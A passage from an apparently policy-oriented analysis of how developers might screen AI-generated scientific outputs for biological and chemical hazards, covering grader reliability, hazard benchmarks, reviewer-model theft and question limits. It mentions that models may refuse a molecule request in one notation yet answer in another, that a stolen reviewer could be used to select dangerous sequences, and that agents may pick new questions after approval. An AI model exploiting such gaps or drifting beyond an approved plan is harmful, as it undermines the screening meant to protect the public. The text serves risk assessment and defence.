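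But it is unclear how many of those flags are right, because Sharma and colleagues have not checked them against human judgments on a large scale. The scores also depended heavily on the model, with GPT-4.1 giving the selected papers an average of 1.16 out of 5 and GPT-OSS 120B giving them 0.19. GPT-4.1's scores varied between repeated runs too. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between runs and 0 means agreement no better than chance, researchers usually want at least 0.80 for firm conclusions. GPT-4.1 fell below that on every sign of risk, and scored only 0.33 on whether an abstract described how to make or obtain something dangerous.

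There is less evidence in chemistry, and it concerns known substances. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) tests whether models refuse to explain how to make 282 molecules, ranging from harmless ones to chemical weapons. It presents each molecule in four notations, because a model may refuse a request in one notation and answer it in another. In *ChEmREF* (2025), the best models scored 63.9% on exams about hazardous materials, though newer models would probably do better. Neither test measures whether a model can recognise a poison that no chemist has seen before, as the list in Case A would require.

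Researchers increasingly use AI to grade the danger of other models' answers. *SciHazard* (2026) argues that these graders often lack scientific expertise and rely on superficial cues. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (2025), Persaud, Lee and colleagues concluded that their own automated grader's accuracy needed more rigorous study.

If several filters react to the same alarming words, they will raise the same false alarms and miss the same hidden hazards. In that case, the estimate of 400 hours is much too low. Adding a third filter would help less than checking a random sample of cleared outputs by hand. The sample would have to be large, since even unfiltered outputs contain only one hazard in 10,000.

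### What the reviewer knows and stores

An AI reviewer can recognise a dangerous change to a virus only if it contains information about what makes such changes dangerous. This requirement conflicts with efforts to keep that information out of AI models. Evo 2, which was trained without data on human viruses, would probably assess the prediction in Case B poorly. A good AI reviewer would need some of the data that Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict.

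Someone who stole such a model could submit their own candidates and keep the ones it flagged, much as Urbina and colleagues reversed their toxicity software. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biological risks from language models, acknowledges that its own pass-or-fail test could help someone select dangerous sequences. Its researchers therefore review each request for the test prompts or the classifier's weights. A developer that lets customers query its reviewer without limit runs a similar risk, even if the weights are secure.

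The flagged findings are also worth stealing. In the example, only one output in 10,000 is hazardous, but about one flagged output in 100 is, so a thief who stole the flagged outputs would have far fewer to search for each hazard. Once specialists finish their review, the company has a list of up to 99 confirmed hazards.

Promptly deleting findings confirmed as hazardous would remove most of this danger, at least when no defender needs them. But a reviewer needs a record of earlier results to spot dangerous combinations. A company could keep short descriptions instead of full results, although this would make some combinations harder to recognise. The reviewing model and the flagged findings should at least be in separate systems, so that one theft doesn't expose both.

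### Limiting the questions instead

Developers could avoid some of this work by limiting which questions their systems pursue. If 100 projects produced the million outputs, specialists could spend ten hours reviewing each project's plan and finish in half a person-year. Refusing a project also leaves no dangerous results to guard. The savings are much smaller when each question produces few results. In OpenAI's mathematics project, reviewers would have had to consider about 4,000 problems beforehand, compared with 372 sets of results afterwards.

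A limit on questions can't catch everything, because a harmless question may have a dangerous answer. An AI agent may also choose new questions long after a person has approved its original plan. The filters that Wintermute and colleagues tested act mostly on requests, and they often make errors. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) want developers to focus on the most dangerous requests and have assembled 542 prompts for testing this. The prompts' labels would let a developer give users different levels of access, so that a verified vaccine designer could ask more than an anonymous user.

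Voluntary limits also depend on developers accepting them. Before the October release, an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI had helped assemble the group and followed its advice on publication, but it refused the request, saying such tests help it develop tools for science. The mathematicians were worried about human understanding and access to the models. A company might accept limits more readily if the concern were mass harm, but it is still unlikely to give up profitable research just because outsiders ask.

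Reviewing questions and outputs together looks more promising than relying on either alone. Suppose specialists identified the riskiest projects, and these accounted for 50,000 of the million outputs and 90 of the 100 hazards. The same filter, applied only to those projects, would raise about 590 flags, 15% of them for real hazards. Specialists could check these flags in roughly 1,200 hours instead of 20,200. However, the review would miss about 11 hazards instead of one, and the time saved depends on whether specialists can tell which projects are risky.

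In Case A, the danger is clear from the question. A company that asks its software for toxic compounds should treat the whole list as hazardous, without needing to read its 40,000 entries. Requiring approval before anyone reverses the search goal would work well here.

A limit would do more harm in Case B, because vaccine designers also need to ask which changes would help a virus evade immunity, so reviewing the output makes more sense. Many filters would flag the university's prediction for the phrase "immune evasion" alone, but they would also flag much harmless vaccine research. A specialist would then have to judge whether the prediction was true and how much it would help an attacker, which could take far longer than two hours.

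The user in Case C can run an open-weight model without any filter, so nobody reviews either the question or the answer.
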